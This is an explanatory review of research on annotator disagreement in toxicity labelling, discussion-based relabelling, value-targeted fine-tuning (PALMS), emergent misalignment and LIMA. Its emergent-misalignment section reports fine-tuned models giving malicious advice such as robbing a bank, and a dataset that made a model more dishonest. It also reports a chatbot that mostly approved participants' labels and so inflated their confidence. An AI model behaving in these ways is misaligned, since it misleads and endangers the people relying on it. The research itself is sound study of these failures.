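One model identifies the group a post targets. Another predicts an annotator's rating from the post and a short description of the annotator, with details such as age, race, politics, the kinds of website they use and whether they consider toxic comments a problem. Fleisig and colleagues trained the second model on the 107,620-comment dataset that Gordon and colleagues used. The system's prediction differed from the targeted group's average rating by 0.59 points, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the annotators.

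Finding the right group was harder. On 100 comments that Fleisig and colleagues labelled by hand, the system identified the groups exactly in 58% and at least partly in 81%. When it identifies the wrong group, it predicts the opinion of people whom the post doesn't concern.

A model given only an annotator's race, their opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, and the social media they use predicted individual ratings just as well as one given the full set of demographic answers. Using the smaller set doesn't require asking annotators about their sexual orientation or gender identity. The model also doesn't need a long record for each annotator, because it works from descriptions.

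Deferring to the targeted group is an appealing rule for slurs, but it is hard to generalise. The system identified racists as the target of some posts, and few people would let racists decide whether criticism of them is acceptable. Fleisig and colleagues note that posts accusing one group of harming another are difficult for their approach. Members of a group also disagree among themselves, and the system predicted the extent of their disagreement much less accurately than their average rating.

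Predicting people's opinions is also no substitute for asking them. Fleisig and colleagues warn against using their model to avoid recruiting people from the groups concerned, and suggest using it to find the posts that most need those people's judgment. If the model flagged the comment that only a tenth of annotators recognise as an attack, the developer could send it to five members of the group concerned, which would be a real improvement on a vote of any five annotators.

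### How much disagreement is avoidable

All these methods assume that dissenting labels are worth preserving. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, object to keeping every label, arguing that any set of labels contains some noise. A developer who keeps the noise, mistaking it for diverse perspectives, will train a model to imitate it.

They think ordinary precautions can prevent much of the noise. They recommend running a small pilot and examining the disagreements it produces, training annotators on practice items, and keeping tasks short enough that people don't tire. Hakimi and colleagues' experience with comments on immigration supports this view, since agreement rose sharply after the team screened workers and replaced one vague question with two clear ones.

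But Kraus and Kroll think only some disagreement is noise, and they place tasks on a scale. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so any disagreement is a mistake. Deciding what an ambiguous photograph shows allows some reasonable disagreement. Identifying sexist or political language requires annotators to draw on their own beliefs and experience, so their differences are information that developers should keep. By this standard, disagreement about hate speech is worth preserving once avoidable errors are removed.

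They also warn against using overly precise definitions to eliminate disagreement. They cite researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, who wrote such precise rules for classifying violence on television that their annotators agreed closely. But the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as an action series about a Texas ranger, so the consistent labels no longer matched what viewers mean by violence.

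Their own case study suggests that people can disagree widely even when researchers follow good practice. A technology company had two filters for blocking unsuitable questions to a chatbot, and they disagreed on 1,011 of 7,795 questions. Kraus and Kroll took 50 that only the stricter filter had flagged, and asked people similar to the company's users whether each called for a subjective or value-based answer. The participants had definitions, an example and a practice question, and the researchers excluded six who failed an attention check. Agreement among the remaining 80 was still low, with an alpha of 0.21, though the questions were unusually contentious.

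### When the system has to give one answer

The company still needed to install one filter. Kraus and Kroll averaged about 16 judgments on each question, found that most people leaned towards "yes", and recommended the stricter filter. A comment section also has to make a single decision, since each comment either stays up or comes down. Recording that 30% of people find a comment hateful only postpones that decision.

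The record does allow a better decision, though. Suppose a platform thinks that leaving a comment up does three times as much harm to a person who finds it hateful as removing it does to a person who doesn't. If 30 of every 100 readers find the comment hateful, leaving it up does 30 × 3 = 90 units of harm and removing it does 70, so the platform should remove it. With this weighting, removal does less harm whenever more than 25% of readers find a comment hateful. A platform that weighs the two harms equally should leave this comment up. A developer who kept only the majority label can't make this calculation, because a comment that 30% of people find hateful has the same label as one that nobody does.

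Another option is to have software handle the clear cases and send the rest to a person. Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz (2024), in *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection*, trained one model to predict both whether a comment is toxic and how much annotators would disagree about it. Moderators set a threshold and review comments whose predicted disagreement exceeds it. The moderator then gives a single answer, which may be the majority's. Villate-Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that sloppy labels are a problem for this design too, because comments that annotators labelled carelessly can look controversial and waste moderators' time.

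### Telling a mistake from a dissent

A developer can't tell from the split in the votes whether a particular dissenting label is a mistake, and with three annotators can barely tell how common the dissent is. If 10% of people object to a comment, at least one of three annotators will object 27% of the time. If 30% object, that rises to 66%. A developer would need about 80 annotators to estimate a 30% share to within ten percentage points.

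Asking the same annotator again is more informative. A dissenter who labels the post again a few weeks later, without a reminder of the earlier answer, will usually repeat a real opinion but not a slip. Davani and colleagues mention earlier work that used annotators' consistency with themselves to separate stable opinions from noise.

A stable answer can still rest on a misunderstanding, so the developer also needs the annotator's reason. The annotator must give that reason at the time of labelling, in defence of the label they chose. HateXplain's highlights do not guarantee this. A highlighted slur shows what the annotator noticed but not why they chose one label over the other. The developer can check a reason such as "He is quoting the insult, not using it" against the post. Annotators can also judge one another's reasons, as they did for Weber-Genzel and colleagues, so a label can count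 as legitimate even if most of them would have chosen a different one.

The workers who labelled each HateXplain post also named the group it targeted, which is one unused clue to whether a disagreement came from a misreading. A dissenter who named a different group from the others probably understood the post differently, and one of the readings may be wrong. A misreading is less likely if all three workers named the same group and still disagreed on the label.

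Another test is whether more information changes a dissenter's answer. When Sap and colleagues told workers that a tweet was probably in African American English, fewer called it offensive. If a dissenter changes their answer after seeing the rest of the conversation or a clearer definition, the disagreement was avoidable. The developer has good reason to treat the answer as a judgment if the dissenter has the same information as everyone else and keeps to it for a reason that fits the post.

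These checks can be limited to the roughly 7,500 HateXplain training posts on which annotators disagreed. Asking each dissenter once more would add about 16% to the original 46,000 labels, but it would assume that only the minority can be mistaken. Asking all three annotators again would add about 49%.

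## What happens when annotators discuss their labels

Asking a dissenter for a reason starts a discussion. The next step is to show that reason to the people who disagree and let everyone label the item again. Voting leaves out this step because it only counts the answers people already have.

Discussion can turn a three-to-two split into a unanimous label in several ways, and the label doesn't show which one occurred. If one annotator recognizes the comment "Whatever you say, boss" as sarcastic and points this out, the others may realize they misread it. Someone may know that a phrase is ordinary in the writer's dialect. Annotators may also discover that they are using different definitions, for example if one counts mocking an opinion as an insult and another counts only mocking a person. Or those in the minority may tire of arguing and give in.

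To separate persuasion from conformity, researchers need to record each person's label before and after the discussion and control what people see in between. One group could see only how the others voted, while another saw only their reasons, with no names or vote counts. If seeing the votes changes as many labels as seeing the reasons, the reasons have little effect of their own. Having annotators relabel alone a few weeks later, which helps tell opinions from slips, is also useful here. Someone who was persuaded should keep the new label, while someone who merely gave in will often return to the old one. Good reasons should also sometimes win the majority over to the minority's answer, so the direction of change is further evidence. Still, following a vote isn't always weakness, since learning that four careful colleagues disagree is a fair reason to reread the comment.

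The order in which people answer matters too. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, had language models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from Reddit. When GPT-4.1 and another model answered simultaneously and then saw each other's verdicts, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1% of disputes. When the models answered in turn, its verdicts depended strongly on the earlier ones. People may behave differently, but an annotator who sees other panel members' labels before answering can also conform without ever changing an answer.

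### A chatbot as the discussion partner

Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, tested whether a chatbot could replace the other people in a discussion. They recruited 133 people in the United States to label two items each. Each person marked an Amazon review as sarcastic or not, and decided whether a sentence expressed that someone had lived or died in a certain place. One such question was whether "Litvinenko died of radioactive poisoning [...] in his home in London" expresses that he lived there.

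Official guidelines determine the correct answer for many of the sentences, and 21 of the 40 had a checkable answer that the study could use. The reviews had no checkable answers, and came from a set chosen because annotators disagreed about them. Neither task requires a value judgment, although whether a comment is an insult often depends on whether it is sarcastic.

Participants then discussed both items with Claude 3 Haiku, an early small model from Anthropic. It was instructed to question them Socratically, asking for evidence and probing their reasoning without bringing in outside facts. After at least two replies per item, participants could keep their label, change it or choose "not sure".

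For comparison, Khadar and colleagues used data from Schaekermann and colleagues (2018), who had crowd workers discuss the same items with each other in live, timed sessions.

| | Discussion with the chatbot | Discussion with other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their label on a review | 6.2% | 11.4% |
| Changed their label on a sentence | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Sentences: correct before | 53.5% | 47.2% |
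| Sentences: correct after | 64.8% | 48.9% |
| Both tasks: "very sure" before | 57.5% | 65.7% |
| Both tasks: "very sure" after | 85.3% | 66.4% |

The difference on reviews could be due to chance. The chatbot's accuracy figures are based on only 71 labels, of which 38 were correct before the discussion and 46 afterwards.

That final score is less impressive than it looks, because "not expressed" was the right answer for 45 of the 71 labels, and a person who gave that answer every time would have scored 63.4%. The participants became stricter, but they also seem to have become better at telling whether the relation was expressed, though the numbers are small. When it was expressed, the share who recognised it fell only from 69% to 65%. When it was not, the share who wrongly saw it fell from 56% to 36%.

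It is less clear that the chatbot's questions caused the gain. No group relabelled the items without a discussion, so some of the gain may come from thinking again. The comparison with human discussion is also uneven because the 2018 data include some labels that workers never discussed, which lowers the apparent rate of change.

The rise in confidence is less welcome. About a third of the checkable sentence labels were still wrong after the discussion, yet participants were "very sure" of 85% of their labels across the two tasks. In its most common type of message, the chatbot approved the participant's label, which would raise confidence in both right and wrong answers. One participant compared it to "an echo chamber", while another felt that it would never accept their reading. On the reviews, few people changed their label, but average confidence still rose. If the same happened with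 hateful comments, annotators who disagreed would seem surer of their labels without having tested them against an opposing view.

The method takes less time than live discussion but is still expensive. Each participant received $5 and spent about 15 minutes labelling and discussing two items, or $2.50 and about eight minutes per item. According to Khadar and colleagues, people in the 2018 study spent up to four hours on ten items, or up to 24 minutes per item, partly because they had to wait for one another.

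### Arguments about checkable answers

The best evidence that discussion can correct shared mistakes comes from earlier experiments in which real workers argued. In Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues' *MicroTalk* (2016), Mechanical Turk workers judged whether a sentence showed that a person had lived somewhere. The official guidelines include rules that few people would guess, such as that a national politician counts as having lived in the country they serve, but working in a place is not enough. Drapeau and colleagues picked 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially hard. On these, the accuracy of majority voting stopped improving after three or four workers and never exceeded 65%, because most workers got the remaining sentences wrong.

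In one experiment on ten of the sentences, 51 workers only gave answers and were right 59% of the time. Another 116 answered, wrote a justification, and then read an argument for the opposite answer before deciding whether to switch. They were right 66% of the time before reading the argument and 71% after, so more than half the gain may have come from writing the justification. Drapeau and colleagues could not rule out that the longer task had kept a different mix of workers.

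Incorrect arguments can persuade annotators. Workers changed their answer 46% of the time after reading arguments written by the researchers and 20% of the time after reading arguments by other workers, but the changes were no more likely to lead to the right answer. In an early version of the system, bad arguments moved almost as many workers away from a correct answer as good ones moved towards it. Workers saw only one opposing argument and no vote count, so group pressure can't have been the main reason they changed their answers.

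The remedy was to keep only workers whose own justifications scored as complex on a readability formula. Those workers were right 78% of the time after reconsidering. With this filter and a statistical method for weighting votes, the system reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote that cost the same. The filter would be hard to defend for toxicity labels, because it selects people who write long, formal sentences, whose sense of what is rude may not be typical.

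*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) paired workers who had given different answers and put them in a live chat. On the same kind of sentence task, discussion raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for single written counterarguments, as in MicroTalk.

Their other task was a word puzzle in which workers had to find a word related to one of several positive clues but to none of the negative ones. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%, though with only 12 workers. Puzzles like this suit discussion unusually well. If "knot" is the proposed answer and "speed" is a negative clue, one person can show the other the problem just by mentioning that a knot is a unit of speed. Expert testers had also checked beforehand that every puzzle had one best answer.

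Pairing workers for discussion gives a minority a chance to persuade others, which a vote does not. A worker who changes their mind can repeat the argument in later chats with people who still hold the old answer. In 16% of the sentence discussions that ended on the correct answer, someone explicitly used reasoning from a previous chat.

Each chat took an average of 225 seconds of worker time, against 14 seconds for reading a single counterargument. The two workers were paid a total of $1 per chat, the price of 20 plain answers at five cents each. Chen, Bragg and colleagues report that the combined answers were still about five points more accurate after allowing for cost. That is a much larger gain than the earlier arithmetic gives for a panel label at the same price, but that arithmetic assumed random errors. These sentences were chosen because they were hard, and on some of them most workers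 were wrong, so extra votes could not help there.

Both systems could also pay people for correct answers. MicroTalk gave a five-cent bonus for a correct final answer, and Cicero paid 25 cents for holding the correct answer at the end of a chat about a puzzle. When annotators discuss whether a comment is hateful, there is usually no correct answer to reward, and a bonus for matching the rest of the panel would encourage dissenters to give in.

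### Discussion without an answer to check

Schaekermann and colleagues pointed out that such work mostly assumed every disagreement could be resolved, so they let workers declare a case irresolvable. Workers changed 3.0% of their labels to "irresolvable" on the sarcastic reviews and 3.2% on the sentences. One would expect a far higher share on the reviews, where no definition settles which label is correct. This suggests that a group's feeling that it can't agree is a poor guide to whether a question has an answer.

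*Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) provides a little evidence on toxicity itself. It measured ambiguity and disagreement separately in ratings of comment toxicity and word similarity. In the most uncertain tenth of cases, interventions aimed at the source of the uncertainty reduced disagreement by 22.2% on word similarity but only 11.2% on toxicity. Ambiguity fell by similar amounts on both (21.4% and 25.7%). This would be expected if people can clear up what a comment means more easily than they can agree on whether it is acceptable.

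When a task has no correct answer, researchers can still test whether a group would decide the same way again. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, reconvened the same online juries on similar cases, changing the pseudonyms so that members didn't realise they had deliberated together before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, although the researchers had expected early remarks to lead juries to different decisions on similar cases. Merging the members' views without deliberation made decisions less consistent.

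Hu and colleagues found that juries reached consensus partly because discussion hardened the opinion that most members already held. A jury that always sides with its initial majority will be consistent even if no one has a good argument.

Repeating a decision with the same people also doesn't show that other people would reach it. Suppose 60% of readers find a comment offensive, and every panel of five discusses it until all members agree with the initial majority. About 68% of panels will then call the comment offensive, and two separate panels will reach opposite unanimous verdicts 43% of the time. Either verdict alone would make the comment look like a clear case. A developer can detect this by giving some items to two panels that never meet, which is a stricter test of a consensus label than agreement within one panel.

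### Sorting disagreements by their cause

Annotators can also discuss their labels to find out why they disagreed, without having to settle on one answer. Schouten, Markov and Vossen did this in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages. Annotators saw each comment within its thread and answered questions about what it implied, such as whom it was about and whether it portrayed them negatively. Three people labelled each of the nearly 3,000 test comments, and a language model labelled the 125,000 training comments.

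The analysis covers 47 English comments. The annotators first went back over their answers with the others' in view, corrected their own mistakes, and said what kind of disagreement remained. They then settled the category for each comment, partly by vote and partly by discussion. The categories were:

- error, where somebody had made a mistake;
- disagreement in name only, where the different answers were all correct;
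- a consequence of an earlier disagreement, with no separate cause;
- subjective difference, where people disagreed but accepted that the other answer rested on a valid reading;
- remaining difference, where none of these explanations was enough.

One comment described police violence at a Belgian protest. One annotator recorded that the police had behaved badly, and another that they had behaved worse than the protesters. The labels differ, but both are true of the comment.

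In the next table, comments with more than one cause appear in the lowest row that applies. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| | Whom the comment is about | Positive or negative portrayal | Kind of claim | All answers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer from the start | 68% | 55% | 38% | 4% |
| Error | 6% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| Disagreement in name only | 11% | 2% | 23% | 32% |
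| Subjective difference | 13% | 6% | 15% | 36% |
| Remaining difference | 2% | 15% | 13% | 22% |

The shares leave out disagreements that merely followed from earlier ones. For instance, if annotators disagree about whether a comment compares two groups, their answers about the second group will differ automatically. This happened on 25 of the 47 comments for one question about the second group, and on 16 for another.

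Across all answers, error alone accounted for only 6% of the comments. Most mismatches were not mistakes, and many disappeared once the annotators compared notes, so a developer would have been wrong to treat them all as mistakes or all as clashes of values. The portrayal question had more plain errors than any other, and the annotators needed only a second look to correct them.

Schouten and colleagues included only comments that all three annotators agreed had a toxic implication, so the table shows how people differ over what a toxic comment implies. It doesn't show how they differ over whether a comment is toxic, which is the dispute that matters most to a moderator. On that question, kappa among the English annotators was 0.35. The annotators also judged their own disagreements, and colleagues may be generous about calling each other's readings valid.

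### When disagreement is worth having

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* that disagreement can improve what a group knows, apart from whether including everyone is fair. They give four reasons, drawn from philosophy and research on teams.

People with different backgrounds know different things and are less likely to make the same mistakes. People who have worked together to understand and resist the mistreatment of a group often notice harms that others miss. Open disagreement makes people give reasons, and they tend to check an opponent's case more carefully than their own. Disagreement among informed people is also evidence that nobody should be too confident, including the developer of a classifier trained on their labels.

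This also applies beyond matters of taste. Fazelpour and Fleisher expect the benefits to be greatest when a task is complex, uncertain, or depends on knowledge that only some people have, and small when the task is routine. The MicroTalk results are consistent with this, since argument helped on sentences chosen for their difficulty. Workers already agree on easy sentences, so there would have been nothing for argument to correct.

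They think annotators should give reasons, and that a label based on a fallacy or on no evidence should count for less, so not every minority view deserves to be kept. They also think expertise on harm to a group comes from engaging with the problem, and that belonging to the group is not enough. They therefore recommend working with community leaders and advocacy groups as well as recruiting by demographics. On this view, Waseem's activists would qualify as experts, while randomly chosen members of the targeted groups might not.

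The argument is weaker when two people understand a comment equally well but weigh its harms differently. One can give sound reasons for allowing a joke about religion, and the other can give sound reasons for removing it. Their disagreement should lower a developer's confidence in either label, but it isn't a reason to train on one rather than the other. Fazelpour and Fleisher deliberately set aside the moral and political reasons for valuing dissent, which are the ones that would matter here. Somebody also has to judge whose reasons are good, and MicroTalk's workers were not reliable judges even when the guidelines settled the answer.

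### What discussion does to dissenters

Fazelpour and Fleisher's main practical complaint is about annotators who work alone and never learn why others disagreed. They make a similar complaint about public consultations on rules for AI that seek agreement without letting participants argue. But they cite research showing that talking can suppress dissent. In socially similar groups, people may keep an objection to themselves to fit in, even when the apparent consensus isn't real. More diverse groups voice more dissent, particularly where members feel they have equal standing.

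This, together with the hardening of majorities in online juries, is good reason to expect some silencing of minority views when panels discuss toxic comments. The evidence is indirect, however, because none of these experiments followed a minority's judgments about hateful or toxic comments through a discussion to see which survived and why.

Some procedures make silencing more likely. In MicroTalk, the first worker to disagree had to write a justification and then read the opposing argument. If that worker switched, the system discarded the justification, on the assumption that the worker no longer believed it. Later workers who gave the prevailing answer had no counterargument to read until someone else dissented. Discarding the justification makes sense for sentences with a right answer, but on a contested comment it could remove the only record of a view that many readers share.

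Khadar and colleagues warn about sending only disputed labels to a chatbot for discussion. Annotators with unusual views would have to defend themselves more often, and would earn less per hour if the extra time went unpaid. The chatbot might also push them towards opinions that were common in its training data. The researchers suggest giving every annotator the same chance of a discussion, or paying for the time it takes. A developer can preserve dissent by storing each person's label and reason before the discussion starts, and recording any later change separately.

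## PALMS: changing a model's stated values with 80 written answers

Developers can also change how a model handles sensitive subjects by writing the answers it should give, without collecting any labels. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) did this at OpenAI with GPT-3, using a training set of 80 answers. GPT-3 is a language model from 2020 that came in sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters.

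PALMS began with eight sensitive topics, including health, politics, relationships and terrorism, and a short written position on each. The position on politics was that the model should be nonpartisan unless human rights or the law are at stake. The position on human characteristics was that it should treat beauty and likeability as subjective. The positions were based largely on US and international human rights law.

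Next they wrote 80 questions. Seventy covered broad topics, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten targeted categories where the model had done badly at first, with questions such as "What makes a person beautiful?" They hired a professional writer to answer all 80 and provided an outline for each of the ten targeted questions. They checked the other answers themselves and edited them to fit the positions. The answer about beauty says that standards differ between people, cultures and generations.

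According to OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021), the whole set was about 120 kilobytes, roughly one five-millionth of GPT-3's training text. Fine-tuning went through it twice, four answers at a time, so the largest model was updated only 40 times. Solaiman and Dennison then tested the model, revised the dataset once based on the results, and fine-tuned again.

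PALMS settled on its dataset size after small trials in which punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question levelled off at about 60 examples. Those are mostly measures of form, so the trials don't show how many examples a model needs to learn a set of values.

### Separating the values from the prose

To test whether any well-written text would improve a model's answers, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia articles. The passages had about the same range of lengths as the 80 written answers but were not chosen to take a particular stance. The control models did not improve as much as the models trained on the answers, which suggests that good prose alone was not enough.

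The test used 40 new questions, five per topic, and each model answered each question three times. Three raters scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. Perspective, the toxicity-scoring service, also scored the answers.

The models trained on the 80 answers consistently got higher ratings and lower toxicity scores than the original models. The control models' toxicity fell in between, so training on good prose helped a little. The gains were largest in the largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, it was the most toxic of the original models, and the fine-tuned version was the least toxic of all. The average ratings at that size were as follows:

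| Topic | Original GPT-3 | After fine-tuning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | 1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Politics | 2.38 | 3.58 | 1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | 1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | 1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 | 1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | 0.42 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | 0.21 |

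When asked how to treat cancer, the original model recommended a diet and disparaged oncologists. The fine-tuned model advised seeing a doctor and listed the usual treatments.

Each topic's figure is based on only 15 answers, but the uneven gains suggest that the choice of examples mattered. Of the five targeted questions that Solaiman and Dennison printed, two are about being beautiful or likeable, which belong to the topic that gained most, and none is about sex or terrorism, the topics that gained least. Still, 34 of the 40 test questions had nothing similar in the training set, so the model must have generalised. Solaiman and Dennison guess that it drew on text from its original training that expressed similar views. If so, they add, the method could in theory support nearly any position.

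One weakness of the control is that its passages were not in question-and-answer form, while the 80 training examples were questions with direct, encyclopedic answers. GPT-3 had not been trained as a chatbot and often followed a question with a rambling essay or a story, so learning to answer the question in a neutral tone could by itself raise ratings and lower toxicity. A set of 80 neutral answers to factual questions would have been a better control. Solaiman and Dennison suggest another control, a set that expresses the opposite values.

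Fine-tuning did little damage to the model's other abilities. The largest model's score moved by less than one percentage point on most of the 18 tests, and the biggest loss was 2.1 points, on adding six-digit numbers. But 13 of the tests measured arithmetic, which was unlikely to change after training on answers about beauty and relationships.

### Whose values the ratings measured

The raters judged whether answers matched positions that Solaiman and Dennison had written themselves. Two researchers with opposite views could have written 80 opposite answers and a matching guide for raters, and perhaps reported equal success. No panel deliberated over the positions, and nobody recorded how many people disagreed with them. The improvement therefore came from writing examples to a clear brief, and the experiment didn't test whether agreement among several people would have made the examples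 better.

PALMS also can't show that 80 careful answers work better than thousands of hasty ones, because Solaiman and Dennison didn't train a model on a large, noisy set. The closest comparison is a failed first attempt, in which one of them wrote the answers herself. That model wrote poorly and tended to give more biased answers. The researchers didn't investigate why, and both sets of answers were small.

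PALMS checked for biases that the final dataset had introduced. Each model completed phrases such as "Muslims are" 800 times, and the paper reported the most common descriptive word. For the largest model, that word changed from "Brotherhood" to "Heterosexual" after fine-tuning. Among the smaller fine-tuned models, the top word was in one case "Tomboy" for women and in another "Intelligence" for Jewish people, while one small model still produced "Terrorism" for Muslims. A single top word is a crude measure, but nobody intended to teach these associations.

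Solaiman and Dennison warn that choosing positions for large groups of people risks marginalising minority voices. For example, when asked "When should I propose?", the fine-tuned model advised the questioner to go by both partners' feelings and readiness. Raters liked the model's answers on relationships, but Solaiman and Dennison note that this one could conflict with non-Western marriage practices. They want members of affected communities to help write the positions.

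Some outlooks may also be harder to teach with so few examples. Johnson, Panai and colleagues note in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) that over 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English. If 80 answers work by drawing out views that are already common in the training text, they will work less well for a community whose views rarely appear there. Solaiman and Dennison acknowledge this limit.

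### Later evidence that small sets shift values

Newer research supports the idea that fine-tuning on written answers strongly influences a model's values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on 11 topics during training. They fine-tuned the models on one of two popular datasets, both far larger than the PALMS set and neither designed to teach values. Fine-tuning on the first, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised a small Llama model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration by 38 percentage points, and neutrality was close to its peak after 9% of the training. The second, a machine-written set of everyday tasks, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points. Later training on standard preference comparisons usually changed stances little, because the preferred and rejected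 answers tended to express similar values.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) tested generalisation more directly than PALMS did. It started with a model trained only to be helpful and fine-tuned it on examples that followed a written set of principles. The examples left out whole categories of harm, but the model became significantly safer in those categories too.

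These changes may not last. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites research in which further fine-tuning quickly erased behaviour learned from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from the models' original training was much more robust. A developer who fine-tunes a model on 80 answers about values and then on a large set of customer-service dialogues should retest the values afterwards.

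### Emergent misalignment

A model that learns a narrow kind of bad behaviour can also start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions in each field, and for each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Models trained on the correct answers did not become misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously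 wrong ones, and a quick read is less likely to catch them.

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues looked for patterns in the model's internal activity that grew stronger after fine-tuning. The most influential one is also active on text spoken by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it improved the misaligned models. They suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the kind of character who would give that advice, including that character's other habits.

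This resembles the guess that the few examples in PALMS draw out something the model has already read. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) add some support in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They searched a million web documents for the source of such patterns in four open models and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible, so the larger models that learned most from the PALMS answers might also learn most from a flawed set. The misalignment appeared late in training, after the model had nearly finished learning the task itself. Stopping early often avoided it, though with medical data this worked in only 67% of cases.

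Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in *An Emergent Mirage*, but they doubt that it is as robust as the first reports implied because they found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data. Wang and colleagues had almost eliminated the misalignment from insecure code with 35 training steps of four correct examples each, even when the examples were health advice. In Rao and colleagues' experiments, such quick recoveries largely disappeared once they controlled for answer length. A handful of good examples may therefore not be enough to undo the damage from bad ones.

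### How an error in a small set can spread

Wang and colleagues also mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code, the insecure share had to reach 75%. The internal pattern linked to bad characters was already stronger at 5%, before any misalignment appeared in tests. In a set of 80 answers, 25% would be 20 answers, 75% would be 60 and 5% would be four. Nobody has shown that the proportions carry over to such a small set, but one writer with a mistaken belief about medicine could easily produce 20 wrong answers.

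Every wrong answer in these experiments was deliberate bad advice, which is probably more dangerous than an honest mistake. But data that nobody meant to be harmful can have side effects too. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) mention in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* that a dataset for teaching business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, which came to light only after the model's release. They also found thousands of datasets, typically of about 150 examples, that read like ordinary training data but change a model's behaviour on other subjects. They were searching for such datasets, so the number doesn't show how common they are.

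Several people can read all of a small dataset. This should catch factual errors and careless phrasing, but it may not reveal side effects. Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to predict what behaviour a dataset would cause, and the researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. An advanced language model was right 86% of the time on the same datasets, so a developer could use one as a first check.

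The developer also has to test the fine-tuned model on subjects that the set doesn't cover. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment spreads unevenly across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. The developer also needs more than one overall score. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight models and 13 datasets, reports that two models with the same rate of misaligned answers can misbehave in quite different ways.

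Crowd labels carry less of this risk, because individual annotators' habits partly cancel. A panel could correct a single writer's habits, but its members can't foresee everything their decisions will affect. If four members outvote the fifth on how to answer a question about marriage, the model may apply the majority's view to questions about family, religion or money that the panel never discussed, and the fifth member will have had no chance to object.

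## LIMA: fine-tuning on 1,000 selected examples

PALMS used 80 written answers to change what a model said about a few sensitive topics. Two years later, *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) used 1,000 examples to turn a pretrained language model into a general assistant. Only a fifth of the examples came from the researchers. The name stands for "Less Is More for Alignment", and later work on small datasets regularly cites the paper as evidence that quality matters more than quantity.

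| Source | Examples | Method of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology sites | 200 | Top-voted answers that passed automatic filters |
| Stack Exchange, other sites | 200 | The same |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | Random articles from a range of categories |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | The team's choice among the most upvoted stories |
| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | One random example from each of 50 tasks |
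| Zhou and colleagues | 200 | Prompts and answers of their own |

LIMA aimed for varied prompts but uniform answers, all in the voice of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, it took the top answer to a popular question if the answer's vote score was at least 10. It then automatically filtered out answers that were too short or too long, used the first person, or referred to other answers.

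Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the largest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, on the 1,000 examples and used no preference training. They trained it on the full set 15 times, in batches of 32. The model's predictions of unseen text, the usual check on training, got worse as its answers got better. They therefore read its answers to 50 prompts held out from training and picked a version from between the fifth and tenth pass, after roughly 160 to 310 updates.

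LIMA proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", the long first stage in which the model is trained on a huge amount of text. On this view, fine-tuning mostly teaches the model which format and style to use with people. If that is right, a small set of fine-tuning examples should be enough.

### Comparisons with the chatbots of 2023

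Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts with those of five other models, all now long obsolete. They rated LIMA's answer as better or about equal

- 43% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4,
- 46% against Anthropic's Claude,
- 58% against Google's Bard,
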